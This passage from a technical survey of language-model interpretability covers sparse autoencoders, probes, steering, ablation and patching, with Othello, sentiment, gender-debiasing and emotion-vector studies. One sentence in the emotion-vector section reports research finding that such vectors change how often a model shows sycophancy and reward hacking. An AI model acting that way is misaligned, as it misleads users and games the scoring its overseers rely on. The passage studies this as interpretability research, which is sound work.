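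Their features often separated the senses of a word. One of the strongest features for *remote* had *wilderness*, *ski* and *camping* as its top words, and another had *button*, *click* and *keyboard*. Klindt and colleagues list *SPINE* as scoring higher on word intrusion than the 2015 method. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues, 2018) reported a similar gain in interpretability for vectors of whole sentences.

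### Word senses in superposition

The word "superposition" was in use decades before the 2022 study of toy models by Elhage and colleagues, which interpretability researchers usually cite as its source. In 1990, Paul Smolensky defined a superpositional representation as one in which the vector for "A and B" is the sum of the vectors for A and for B. LSA's passage vectors fit that definition, apart from a scaling factor, because each is an average of word vectors. The 2022 sense is narrower because it also requires more features than dimensions.

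Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, described both properties in static word vectors. Their claim was that the senses of an ambiguous word "reside in linear superposition" within its one vector. For *tie*,

v(*tie*) ≈ α₁ v(*tie* as clothing) + α₂ v(*tie* as a drawn match) + α₃ v(*tie* as a physical act) + …

The sense vectors are hypothetical vectors that training would produce if someone had labelled every *tie* in the corpus with its sense. Arora and colleagues proved that, under a simple model of how text arises, each sense's weight α is the share of occurrences that have that sense. In the model, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average of its contexts. The average over all occurrences of *tie* is a weighted average of the averages for each sense, so the vector for *tie* is a weighted average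 of the sense vectors, with the same weights.

To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and trained new vectors for them. With 1,000 merged pairs, the new GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90 percent of the vocabulary, the cosine was still 0.77.

Knowing that *tie* is a sum does not reveal what the parts are, because any vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by making all words share one dictionary. The clothing sense of *tie* should then use the same direction as *shoe* and *jacket*. They used sparse coding with about 2,000 directions, which they called atoms of discourse, and allowed each word at most five. The five atoms for *tie* had these nearest words:

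- *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat*
- *season*, *teams*, *winning*
- *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser*
- *wires*, *cables*, *wiring*
- *operatic*, *soprano*, *mezzo*

The opera singers are a mistake, and Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often wrong.

In a more systematic test, the method had to pick out a word's true senses from a list of 20, most of which belonged to other words. For *bat*, the list might include descriptions of a flying animal, a cricket bat and a lawsuit. When it chose four senses per word, 65 percent of its choices were correct, and it found 75 percent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well.

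Arora and colleagues published a dictionary of 2,000 overlapping directions in a 300-dimensional space, with at most five in use at a time, six years before the toy models. A word's active atoms were the same in every sentence, so the atoms for clothing and wiring were both active whenever *tie* appeared. To decide which sense a sentence used, they needed a separate calculation that compared each atom with an average of the surrounding words' vectors. A transformer's activation for *tie* already depends on the sentence, so an SAE can find the clothing feature active in one sentence and inactive in another.

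### From word lists to activations

Cunningham and colleagues studied two small language models from the Pythia family. Bricken and colleagues studied the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features but focused on one with 4,096.

| | Input | Dimensions → dictionary | Active at once | How features get names | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
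| Faruqui and colleagues | Word vectors | 300 → 3,000 (GloVe) | About 270 | Top-ranked words | Word intrusion |
| Arora and colleagues | Word vectors | 300 → about 2,000 | At most 5 | Nearest words | Picking true senses from a list |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Word vectors | 300 → 1,000 | Target of about 150 or fewer | Top-ranked words | Word intrusion |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Activations | 512 → 1,024 (smaller model) | Depends on λ | GPT-4 describes text samples | Predicting activations from the description |
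| Bricken and colleagues | Activations | 512 → 4,096 | Depends on λ | A person or Claude describes text samples | Human ratings and predicted activations |

The methods have much in common except in the last two columns. Researchers name a word-vector feature from a list of words. A feature of activations can depend on the surrounding text, so they have to read passages in which it is active, and with thousands of features they need a language model to do most of the reading.

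Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 five passages in which a feature was strongly active and asked for a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on every token of other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Scores varied considerably among the first five features in one dictionary. The feature described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while the one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

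They then scored 150 directions from each of four other methods in the same way: the model's own coordinates, random directions, ICA and principal component analysis (PCA), which is SVD after subtracting the average. SAE features scored clearly higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than the other methods.

ICA is essentially the method that Honkela and colleagues applied to word counts in 2010, so the gain over earlier methods depends heavily on the layer. The test may understate this gain in late layers, because the describing model receives only the text that activates a feature, and a late feature may be easier to describe by the words it makes more likely. But the test may also overstate the gain, because ICA was slow to run and so had less data to learn from.

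Cunningham and colleagues also found that dictionaries with *fewer* directions than the activations have dimensions got about the same scores as larger ones, though they reconstructed the activations less well. The features therefore seem to be easy to describe because of sparsity. Good descriptions are not in themselves evidence of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

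Bricken and colleagues compared their features with the model's individual neurons rather than with PCA or ICA. One of them rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable", the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. They also trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest match among the second model's features. The median correlation between matches was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. In an earlier, similar check, Arora and colleagues reran their sparse coding from new random starts and found mostly the same atoms, but they kept the word vectors fixed.

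In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Some of these features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images.

This growth came partly from faster computers and partly from having more vectors to train on. A static model supplies one vector per word, and Subramanian and colleagues trained on 15,000 of them. If the dictionary were as large as the vocabulary, each word could have its own direction, and the reconstruction would be perfect but useless, so Arora and colleagues kept their dictionary small. Activations remove this limit because each occurrence of a word gives a new vector. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion of them.

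### A hundred features for "the"

Many of the extra features in these dictionaries respond to one token in one kind of context. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to *the*, each in a different kind of text. A smaller dictionary has one feature for *the* in mathematical prose, where larger ones have several, for machine learning, abstract algebra and other subjects. A dictionary for static word vectors can't have such features, because *the* has the same vector in every context.

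Some of this splitting may come from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model stores "this token is *the*" and "this is a physics text" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. As in the example with x = (1, 1), a dictionary with a separate entry for each has a penalty of 2λ, and one with a single entry for "*the* in a physics text" has a penalty of 1.41λ. Giving common combinations their own entries can therefore lower a large dictionary's penalty, whether or not the model represents them as units.

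Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that at least some of the combinations are real. If the model kept the two directions separate, its prediction of the next word would add the effect of a direction that promotes words that follow *the* to the effect of one that promotes words from physics. A combined feature allows a sharper prediction. The feature for *the* in machine-learning text raises the probability of *dataset* and *classifier*. But a plain sum of the two directions would also raise the probability of nouns from machine learning, so this evidence only weakly distinguishes the two explanations.

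The number of features in a dictionary is a poor estimate of the number of concepts in a model. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty λ, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out as correct.

### Deriving the objective from a topic model

Arora and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their atoms resembled the output of topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of themes. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives this connection, starting from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a 2003 topic model that uses the same word counts per document as LSA. In LDA, each document has its own mixture of topics, such as 70 percent football and 30 percent finance. To produce each word, the model draws a topic from the mixture and then a word from that topic's vocabulary.

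Girrbach and Akata replace the words with small vectors. Each contribution to a document draws a topic, takes a direction close to that topic's main direction and multiplies it by a random strength. The document's vector is the sum of all these contributions plus noise. They then make three assumptions:

- A document has a huge number of contributions, each tiny, with a finite total.
- All contributions from a topic point in exactly the same direction.
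- Given the document's mixture, the total strengths of the topics are independent of one another.

The document's vector x is then Wa plus noise. The columns of W are the topic directions, and each entry of a is the document's total strength times one topic's share. With a total strength of 10, the document about football and finance has strengths of 7 and 3. If all mixtures are equally likely in advance and larger totals are exponentially less likely, the most probable a for a given x is the one that minimises

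‖x − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β is the rate at which larger totals become less likely. Multiplying by 2σ² gives the sparse-coding objective, with λ = 2σ²β. The topics are the dictionary, and their strengths in a document are the code.

The derivation has a weak step. Girrbach and Akata replace the topic shares that a document happens to receive with its underlying mixture, which requires κ, a quantity that reflects the combined size of the contributions, to be large. But they set κ to 1 to get the simple penalty at the end. The final model leads to the SAE objective, but it is not quite the limit of the LDA-like process they started from.

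A shorter derivation gives the same formula. Suppose a vector is a sum of any directions plus noise, and each direction's strength independently follows an exponential distribution. The most probable strengths then minimise the same expression, whether the directions represent topics, word senses or steps in a calculation. The earlier derivation therefore shows that an SAE can serve as a topic model, but not that its features must be topics.

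SAEs work well as topic models. Girrbach and Akata trained them on document vectors from five text collections, merged the features into 50 to 500 topics and ran a word-intrusion test with a language model as the judge. With 50 topics, the judge found the intruding word 54 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the best of eight other topic models and 17 percent for guessing. The SAEs still led at 500 topics.

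They conclude that features are themes that combine to explain a vector, rather than separate controls for a model's behaviour, and suggest that this may be why steering with SAE features has often disappointed. The training objective supports a weaker claim. It rewards reconstruction and sparsity and has no term for what the model does next, so training doesn't ensure that a feature will be a good control, though it may still be one. Their experiments used vectors for whole documents and images, where one would expect to find themes, rather than the activations of single tokens.

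### SAEs on untrained transformers

If SAE features describe what a language model has learned, an SAE should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models, to the same models before training, and to versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size.

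A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to predict whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores, especially the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

The control, an untrained transformer, suggests an explanation. Its vector for *span* is random but the same every time the word appears, and the random layers above preserve much of that regularity. An SAE can therefore find a direction that is active on *span* and little else, and "the word *span*" describes that direction very well.

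Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differ in how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Training therefore produces more abstract features, but the usual score does not reflect this.

Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many single-token features, along with others they could not interpret. The two results are compatible, since Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models.

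This problem is more basic than the one static baselines revealed for probes, because static vectors contain real word statistics. A transformer with random weights and random token vectors has learned none, yet its features can still get good descriptions. A high average score is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything, even which words occur together. Comparing SAE features with those of a random model should be routine, as Heap and colleagues recommend. Scoring a dictionary for static word vectors in the same way would also be useful, because it would show how many of the more abstract features can come from word statistics.

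### Probes, discovery and later computation

Another criticism of SAEs is that they do worse than linear probes, a finding Girrbach and Akata attribute to a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues. There is good reason to expect this when the researcher already knows which property to look for. A probe learns from labelled examples and can use the whole activation, whereas an SAE has to choose its directions without labels and loses some information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Linear regression, the older tool, is therefore the sensible default for detecting a known property.

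The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for. Bricken and colleagues found three features for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. One was active mostly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled them until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text, which they did not find in the strings for the other two. Few people would have thought to train a probe to detect encoded text. Murphy, Faruqui and Arora and their colleagues had also used sparse coding for discovery, but they could find only groups of words.

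Girrbach and Akata (2026) accept the criticisms and propose using SAEs to survey large collections of text and images. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object instead to how researchers name features. They argue that a description based on the text that activates a feature captures only a correlation and leaves out what changes in the model when the feature is active.

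Liu and Deng instead read a feature's role from the weights. They multiply its direction by the model's output vectors, which gives every token a score for how much the feature promotes it. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens were variants of *trust*, *distrust* and *mistrust*. Arora and colleagues named their atoms in nearly the same way in 2016, by listing the nearest words. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models had a clearly related set of top tokens, although that share depends on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection.

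They then removed such features from the activations one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of the same size. Part of this difference follows from the algebra, because a direction that lines up with a token's output vector directly raises that token's score unless later layers cancel the effect. The experiment therefore mainly shows that later layers do not cancel it.

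Liu and Deng's other measurement has no precedent in the work on word vectors, because no later layer takes a sparse word vector as input. They multiplied each feature's direction by the weights of the next attention layer, which determine which tokens a token attends to and which attend to it. Features were most involved in attention in the middle layers. A feature can matter to attention in this way without promoting any recognisable set of words, so a description based only on words would miss this role.

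## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses the direction

A probe can find information that the network does not use. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on the board game Othello and fitted probes to predict what was on each square. When they fitted the same kind of probe to the network before training, it was wrong on about 26 percent of squares, compared with 47 percent for always answering "empty". But the untrained network picked an illegal move 93 percent of the time, so it wasn't using that information. Its random weights had preserved some information about the earlier moves.

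In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in activations. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from its presence. In an intervention experiment, the researcher goes further by changing an activation, letting the rest of the model run, and checking whether the output changes in the expected way.

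### Three ways to edit an activation

Suppose a model's activation for "This movie was great" is h = (5, 0), and a researcher thinks that the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, stands for positive sentiment. The reading along d is h · d = 3. There are three common edits:

- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction, h + αd. With α = 2 the activation becomes (6.2, 1.6) and the reading rises to 5. The model's continuation should become more positive.
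- **Ablation** removes the direction, h − (h · d)d. The activation becomes (3.2, −2.4) and the reading falls to 0. If the model relies on d to judge reviews, it should now judge them worse.
- **Activation patching** copies a value from another input. If "This movie was terrible" has a reading of −3, patching along d gives h + (−3 − 3)d = (1.4, −4.8). The model should now treat the review as negative.

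Patching can also replace the whole activation. It has an advantage over steering because the new value comes from a real text, whereas steering with a large α can push the activation far outside what the model normally computes.

### Removing gender from word2vec

Researchers were ablating directions in static word vectors by 2016. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove gender stereotypes from word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They took the differences within ten word pairs, such as *she* − *he* and *woman* − *man*, and used their first principal component as the gender direction g. For every word that should be gender-neutral, such as *nurse*, they subtracted the component along g and rescaled the result to length 1. Words like *queen* and *father* kept their gender. They also made each neutral word equally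 distant from both words in pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*.

To measure the effect, the researchers used the vectors to generate 150 analogies to *she* and *he* and asked ten people to judge each one. The share of analogies that at least half the judges called stereotyped fell from 19 percent before the edit to 6 percent after it. The original vectors completed "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to" with *nurse*, and the edited ones with *physician*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

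Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the bias remained after the edit. They took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards *he* and the 500 most towards *she*, and clustered their edited vectors into two groups. The groups matched the original lean for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited vectors predicted the original lean of 4,000 others with 88.9 percent accuracy, down from 98.3 percent. The classifier was more accurate on vectors from a different method, which builds them with gender confined to one coordinate, than on the edited vectors.

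A short calculation shows why. Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* have a cosine of 0.5, and each has a component of 0.2 along g. After the edit, their cosine is

(0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) = 0.46 / 0.96 ≈ 0.48

The words are nearly as close as before, because little of their similarity came from g. In the real vectors, the 327 occupation words had an average absolute cosine of only 0.08 with g. *Nurse* therefore keeps its old neighbours, many of which also used to lean towards *she*. Gonen and Goldberg write that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

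Bolukbasi and colleagues edited word vectors with the same arithmetic as ablation in a language model, but their edited vectors did not feed into later steps of a network. A search engine or a program that sorts CVs could take the vectors as input, but someone else would have built that program, and its behaviour would reveal nothing about word2vec. In a transformer, the same training run produces both the activations and the layers that use them, so the effect of an edit is evidence about how the model works.

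### Mine and yours in Othello

Othello is a good test case because every position has a known set of legal moves. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares such as A4, without giving it the board or the rules. The trained model's top choice was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. A version trained without any games starting with C5, one of the four possible openings, made illegal choices only 0.02 percent of the time, so it had not just memorised games.

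Linear probes for black, white and empty did badly on this model, but small nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7 percent of squares. Li and colleagues concluded that the model stored the board nonlinearly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. A linear probe labeled 62 to 75 percent of squares correctly, depending on the layer, when it had to distinguish black from white. It labeled over 99 percent correctly when it had to distinguish discs belonging to the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours").

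Labelling discs as mine or yours gives the same information as labelling them black or white, once one knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc of mine and −1 for one of yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour is m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can't compute this product from a weighted sum of m and t. This also explains the score of 75 percent. About 53 percent of squares are empty and easy to recognise, so a probe that gets all of those right and guesses the colour of the rest would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76 percent.

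Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out.

| Edit | Errors per position without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
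| Same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc, adding one linear direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, adding one linear direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The last two rows are from Nanda and colleagues, who added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for the square at every layer. An error of 0.10 means about one wrong move in every 20 positions.

This is much stronger evidence than a probe score. The model could not have memorised the right moves for boards that no legal game reaches. The edit also cannot work just by making a fixed set of moves more likely, because the effect of flipping a disc on E6 depends on every disc in line with it. The same added vector has to produce different moves in different positions, so later layers must be combining it with the rest of the board.

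Othello models are tiny and trained only on Othello, which limits what we can infer from them about language models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven standard language-model designs on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. That makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one network, but the setting is still a game with perfectly regular rules.

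### Sentiment and commas

Turney and Littman found a good–bad direction in word statistics in 2003. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models use one. They studied GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and found the direction from short template reviews such as "I thought this movie was *incredible*, I *enjoyed* it". They then patched along this direction in 460 pairs of positive and negative phrases from real film reviews, and counted how often Pythia-1.4B's answer switched between positive and negative.

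| How they found the direction | Answers flipped, template reviews | Answers flipped, real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximise the effect of patching | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference of averages | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

These are the best results across layers, and the real phrases are ones that the model had classified correctly before the edit. The older method, taking the difference of averages, found a direction that the model uses, but on real reviews this direction flipped only a third as many answers as the one trained for that purpose. The two directions were similar in GPT-2 small's first layer, with a cosine of 0.87. A direction that is useful for detecting a property can evidently be mediocre for changing it, as Yao and colleagues would predict.

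Ablation produced a similar result. Tigges and colleagues removed the trained direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from 100 to 62 percent. Random guessing would be 50 percent accurate, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76 percent. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point.

They also found that the model stores sentiment on punctuation. Ablating the direction only at commas caused a loss of 18 points, nearly half of the total, although commas are neither positive nor negative. In stories such as "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", changing the information that later tokens could take from the commas affected the prediction of John's mood about as much as changing the words before them. When the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences after each statement, the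 full stops eventually mattered slightly more than the statements. The model apparently stores a summary of a clause at its end and uses it later. LSA has no later step that could use such a summary.

A single direction captures only part of the difference between a positive and a negative text. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between positive and negative texts pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience, with cosines above 0.95. However, removing that direction from the difference within an individual pair left 83 to 91 percent of the difference's length.

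Much of the remainder is probably just different wording, but some of it depends on how the text expresses the sentiment. When Du and colleagues steered Llama with the part of the remainder that tracks tone, the steered text was judged closer to the target tone in 92.8 percent of blind comparisons, and it kept the requested sentiment in 98.7 percent of cases. As in the gender experiments on word2vec, a direction can be reliable, and even causally important, and still be a small part of how the vectors differ.

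### Emotion vectors and preferences

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories, averaged its activations over the stories, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary.

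Static word vectors can recognise many of these emotions from the stories, but they barely differ between scenarios in which only one quantity changes. In one scenario, a user writes that they feel great, have just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol (a painkiller that is dangerous in overdose), and would like help getting more. At the digit, the early layers show no clear difference. In later layers, the reading for "terrified" is higher for the dangerous dose, especially at the last token before the model's reply, so the model must be combining the number with the drug. This result comes from decoding, so it does not show that the reading affects the reply.

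Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's stated preferences. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. From these choices they computed an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. The reading for "blissful" on the words of an activity correlated with its score at 0.71, and the reading for "hostile" at −0.74.

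They then steered the model at the words of half the activities and left the other half alone. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been winning half its comparisons would win about 77 percent with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotion vectors, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). They also report that the vectors affect how often the model shows misaligned behaviours such as sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

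The agreement across 35 vectors is impressive, but they are not 35 independent tests. The largest component of the emotion vectors runs from negative to positive feelings and accounts for 26 percent of their variance. If the model just preferred activities with a more positive reading, "blissful" and "hostile" would behave as they did, and so would most of the other vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues are not surprised by the layout of the vectors and expect that embeddings of the emotion words alone might show something similar. The new finding is that the model's choices depend on the vectors.

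### AxBench and the older methods

The sentiment and emotion studies both used differences of averages, although SAEs had become the better-known tool. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches in AxBench, a benchmark that scores methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model towards it. Simple methods such as the difference of averages did best at detection, and prompting steered models better than any method that edits activations. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

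Some of this was expected, because SAEs learn without labels and researchers usually name SAE features by the texts that activate them, not by their effect on the output. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues reported that SAE steering improved two- to threefold when they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, which brought it close to the supervised methods. A more recent reply is titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*.

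So the ranking depends on how one chooses and tunes the features, and AxBench does not settle how well SAEs work. It does show that any new method needs the difference of averages, Turney and Littman's formula from over twenty years ago, as a baseline. A method that cannot beat this baseline on a task is not yet worth the extra effort for that task. The success of prompting is a reason not to edit activations when a written instruction would work, but prompting cannot be used to find which direction the model uses.

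### Influence without normal use

A steering effect shows that a direction *can* change the output, but not that the model uses the direction on ordinary text. A small example shows how even patching, the more careful method, can change the output through a direction that the model does not ordinarily use.

Let an activation have two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 on real text, and the model's verdict simply copies it. This model makes no use of sentiment. Now patch a positive review, (1, 0), with the value from a negative one, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction d = (0.71, 0.71). The readings along d are 0.71 and −0.71, so the result is

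(1, 0) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, −1)

The edit changes the verdict from 0 to −1 by moving information from a coordinate that the rest of the model doesn't use into one that never varies on real text. The change wrongly suggests that the model was using sentiment before the edit.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the structure such edits find is real. Both have a point, because the route from the second coordinate to the verdict exists in the network, but it cannot explain the model's ordinary behaviour if no real input activates it.

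In the example, patching the whole activation gives (−1, 0), and the verdict stays at 0. A direction that has more effect than the entire activation is therefore suspicious. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues flipped 58 percent of answers by patching the relevant attention heads along the sentiment direction, and 97 percent by patching them along all directions. One would expect this order if the model normally uses the direction. They acknowledge that the direction trained to maximise the patching effect could overfit or push activations outside their normal range. The difference of averages is safer because it was not chosen for its effect on the output, and it still flipped 17 percent of answers on real reviews, compared with 0.6 percent for a random direction.

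Choosing the right label for a direction is a separate problem. If steering with a "blissful" vector makes an activity more attractive, the vector might represent bliss, pleasantness or approval. The steering experiments with rating scales also showed that side effects on related scales are common. A better test would compare vectors that are equally positive but stand for different emotions, and check whether each changes the output in its own way. The label "this disc is mine" in the Othello experiments passes a test of this kind, because it predicts exactly which moves should become legal. A slightly wrong label, such as "this disc is black", would predict the wrong moves half the time.

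A probe's label can be wrong even when the probe scores well. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to find emotions that a speaker has but does not necessarily express. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue (chance is 7 percent). But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues, and they did not treat the probe as evidence of a lasting emotional state.

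A model may have more than one way to reach an answer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, their Othello model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Perhaps simpler rules are enough by then because few squares are empty. Yet editing the model's representation of the board in these later positions still changed the moves, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11. So the model may not need the board directions to find the legal moves, even though they affect its output.

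When researchers ablate, or remove, part of a model, later layers sometimes compensate for the loss. Tigges and colleagues mention this as one reason their account of sentiment is incomplete. A small effect from ablating a direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally ignores it.

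## Tests of context and computation: what one fixed vector per word cannot do

"Ann is in Paris and Bob is in Rome" and "Ann is in Rome and Bob is in Paris" contain the same nine words, so their word vectors have the same average. A probe on that average gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right about only one of them. This static baseline is at chance on who is where, however good the word vectors are. A language model that answers correctly must compute something more than an average of word vectors.

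Keeping the word vectors in order doesn't let a linear probe tell whether Ann is in Paris or Rome. Let n be 1 if the sentence names Ann first and −1 if it names Bob first, and let c be 1 if Paris comes first and −1 if Rome does. Ann is in Paris exactly when n × c = 1. As with the colour of an Othello disc, a linear probe can't compute this product.

### Senses, sums and roles before transformers

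Vectors that depend on context are older than transformers. In 1998, Hinrich Schütze gave each occurrence of an ambiguous word its own vector by adding up the vectors of the words around it. He then clustered these sums and treated each cluster as a sense. This could separate *suit* near *judge* and *filed* from *suit* near *jacket* and *wore*. But a sum ignores word order. If the window covers the whole sentence, *Paris* gets the same vector in "Ann is in Paris and Bob is in Rome" as in "Bob is in Paris and Ann is in Rome."

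Ten years later, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata compared ways of combining a noun's vector with a verb's. Suppose the two coordinates measure association with animals and with dyes. *Ran* is (4, 4), since both horses and colours can run, and *horse* is (6, 1). Adding gives (10, 5) for "the horse ran", while multiplying coordinate by coordinate gives (24, 4), which favours the galloping sense much more strongly. Multiplication also matched people's similarity ratings better than addition did, though much less closely than people matched one another. Like plain addition, it gives the same result whichever word comes first. Mitchell and Lapata also tried sums with different weights for noun and verb, which are sensitive to order but still blend the two words into one vector.

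McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trace this difficulty to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem: how a network can record which pieces of information belong together. Paul Smolensky, one of the co-authors, had proposed a solution in 1990. His tensor product representations pair each *filler* (a piece of content) with a *role* (its place in the structure) by multiplying every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. The results are then added up:

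T = *Paris* ⊗ *Ann* + *Rome* ⊗ *Bob*

Let the roles be *Ann* = (1, 0) and *Bob* = (0, 1), and the fillers *Paris* = (2, 1) and *Rome* = (1, 3). T is a table with columns (2, 1) and (1, 3). Multiplying it by the vector for *Ann* returns the first column, which is *Paris*. If the cities are swapped, the columns swap too, and the same multiplication returns *Rome*. This recovery is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

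The drawback is size, since 300-dimensional fillers and roles produce a table of 90,000 numbers. Tony Plate's holographic representations of 1995 avoid this with circular convolution, which mixes two vectors of 300 numbers into a third of the same length. Retrieval returns a noisy version of *Paris*, and a search through the known vectors finds the closest match. *Attention as Binding* (2025) reviews vector symbolic architectures, the family of methods that grew from this work.

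Smolensky and Plate could therefore represent who is where, even though they built their representations from static vectors. But a designer had to choose the roles, and neither showed that a network trained on ordinary text would learn anything similar.

### Copying from earlier in the text

The simplest computation of this kind in a transformer uses two attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work together. First, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's activation. In a later layer, an induction head finds an earlier token whose stored information matches the current token, and raises the probability that this earlier token comes next. If a story has mentioned "Ann Quill" and *Ann* has just appeared again, the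 two heads make *Quill* more likely.

Researchers find these heads by running the model on a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself. An induction head attends from a token's second appearance to the token that followed its first. Associations learned in training don't help because the order is random. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text for prediction. Their evidence for the connection was causal in small models without the usual feed-forward layers, but mostly correlational in large ones.

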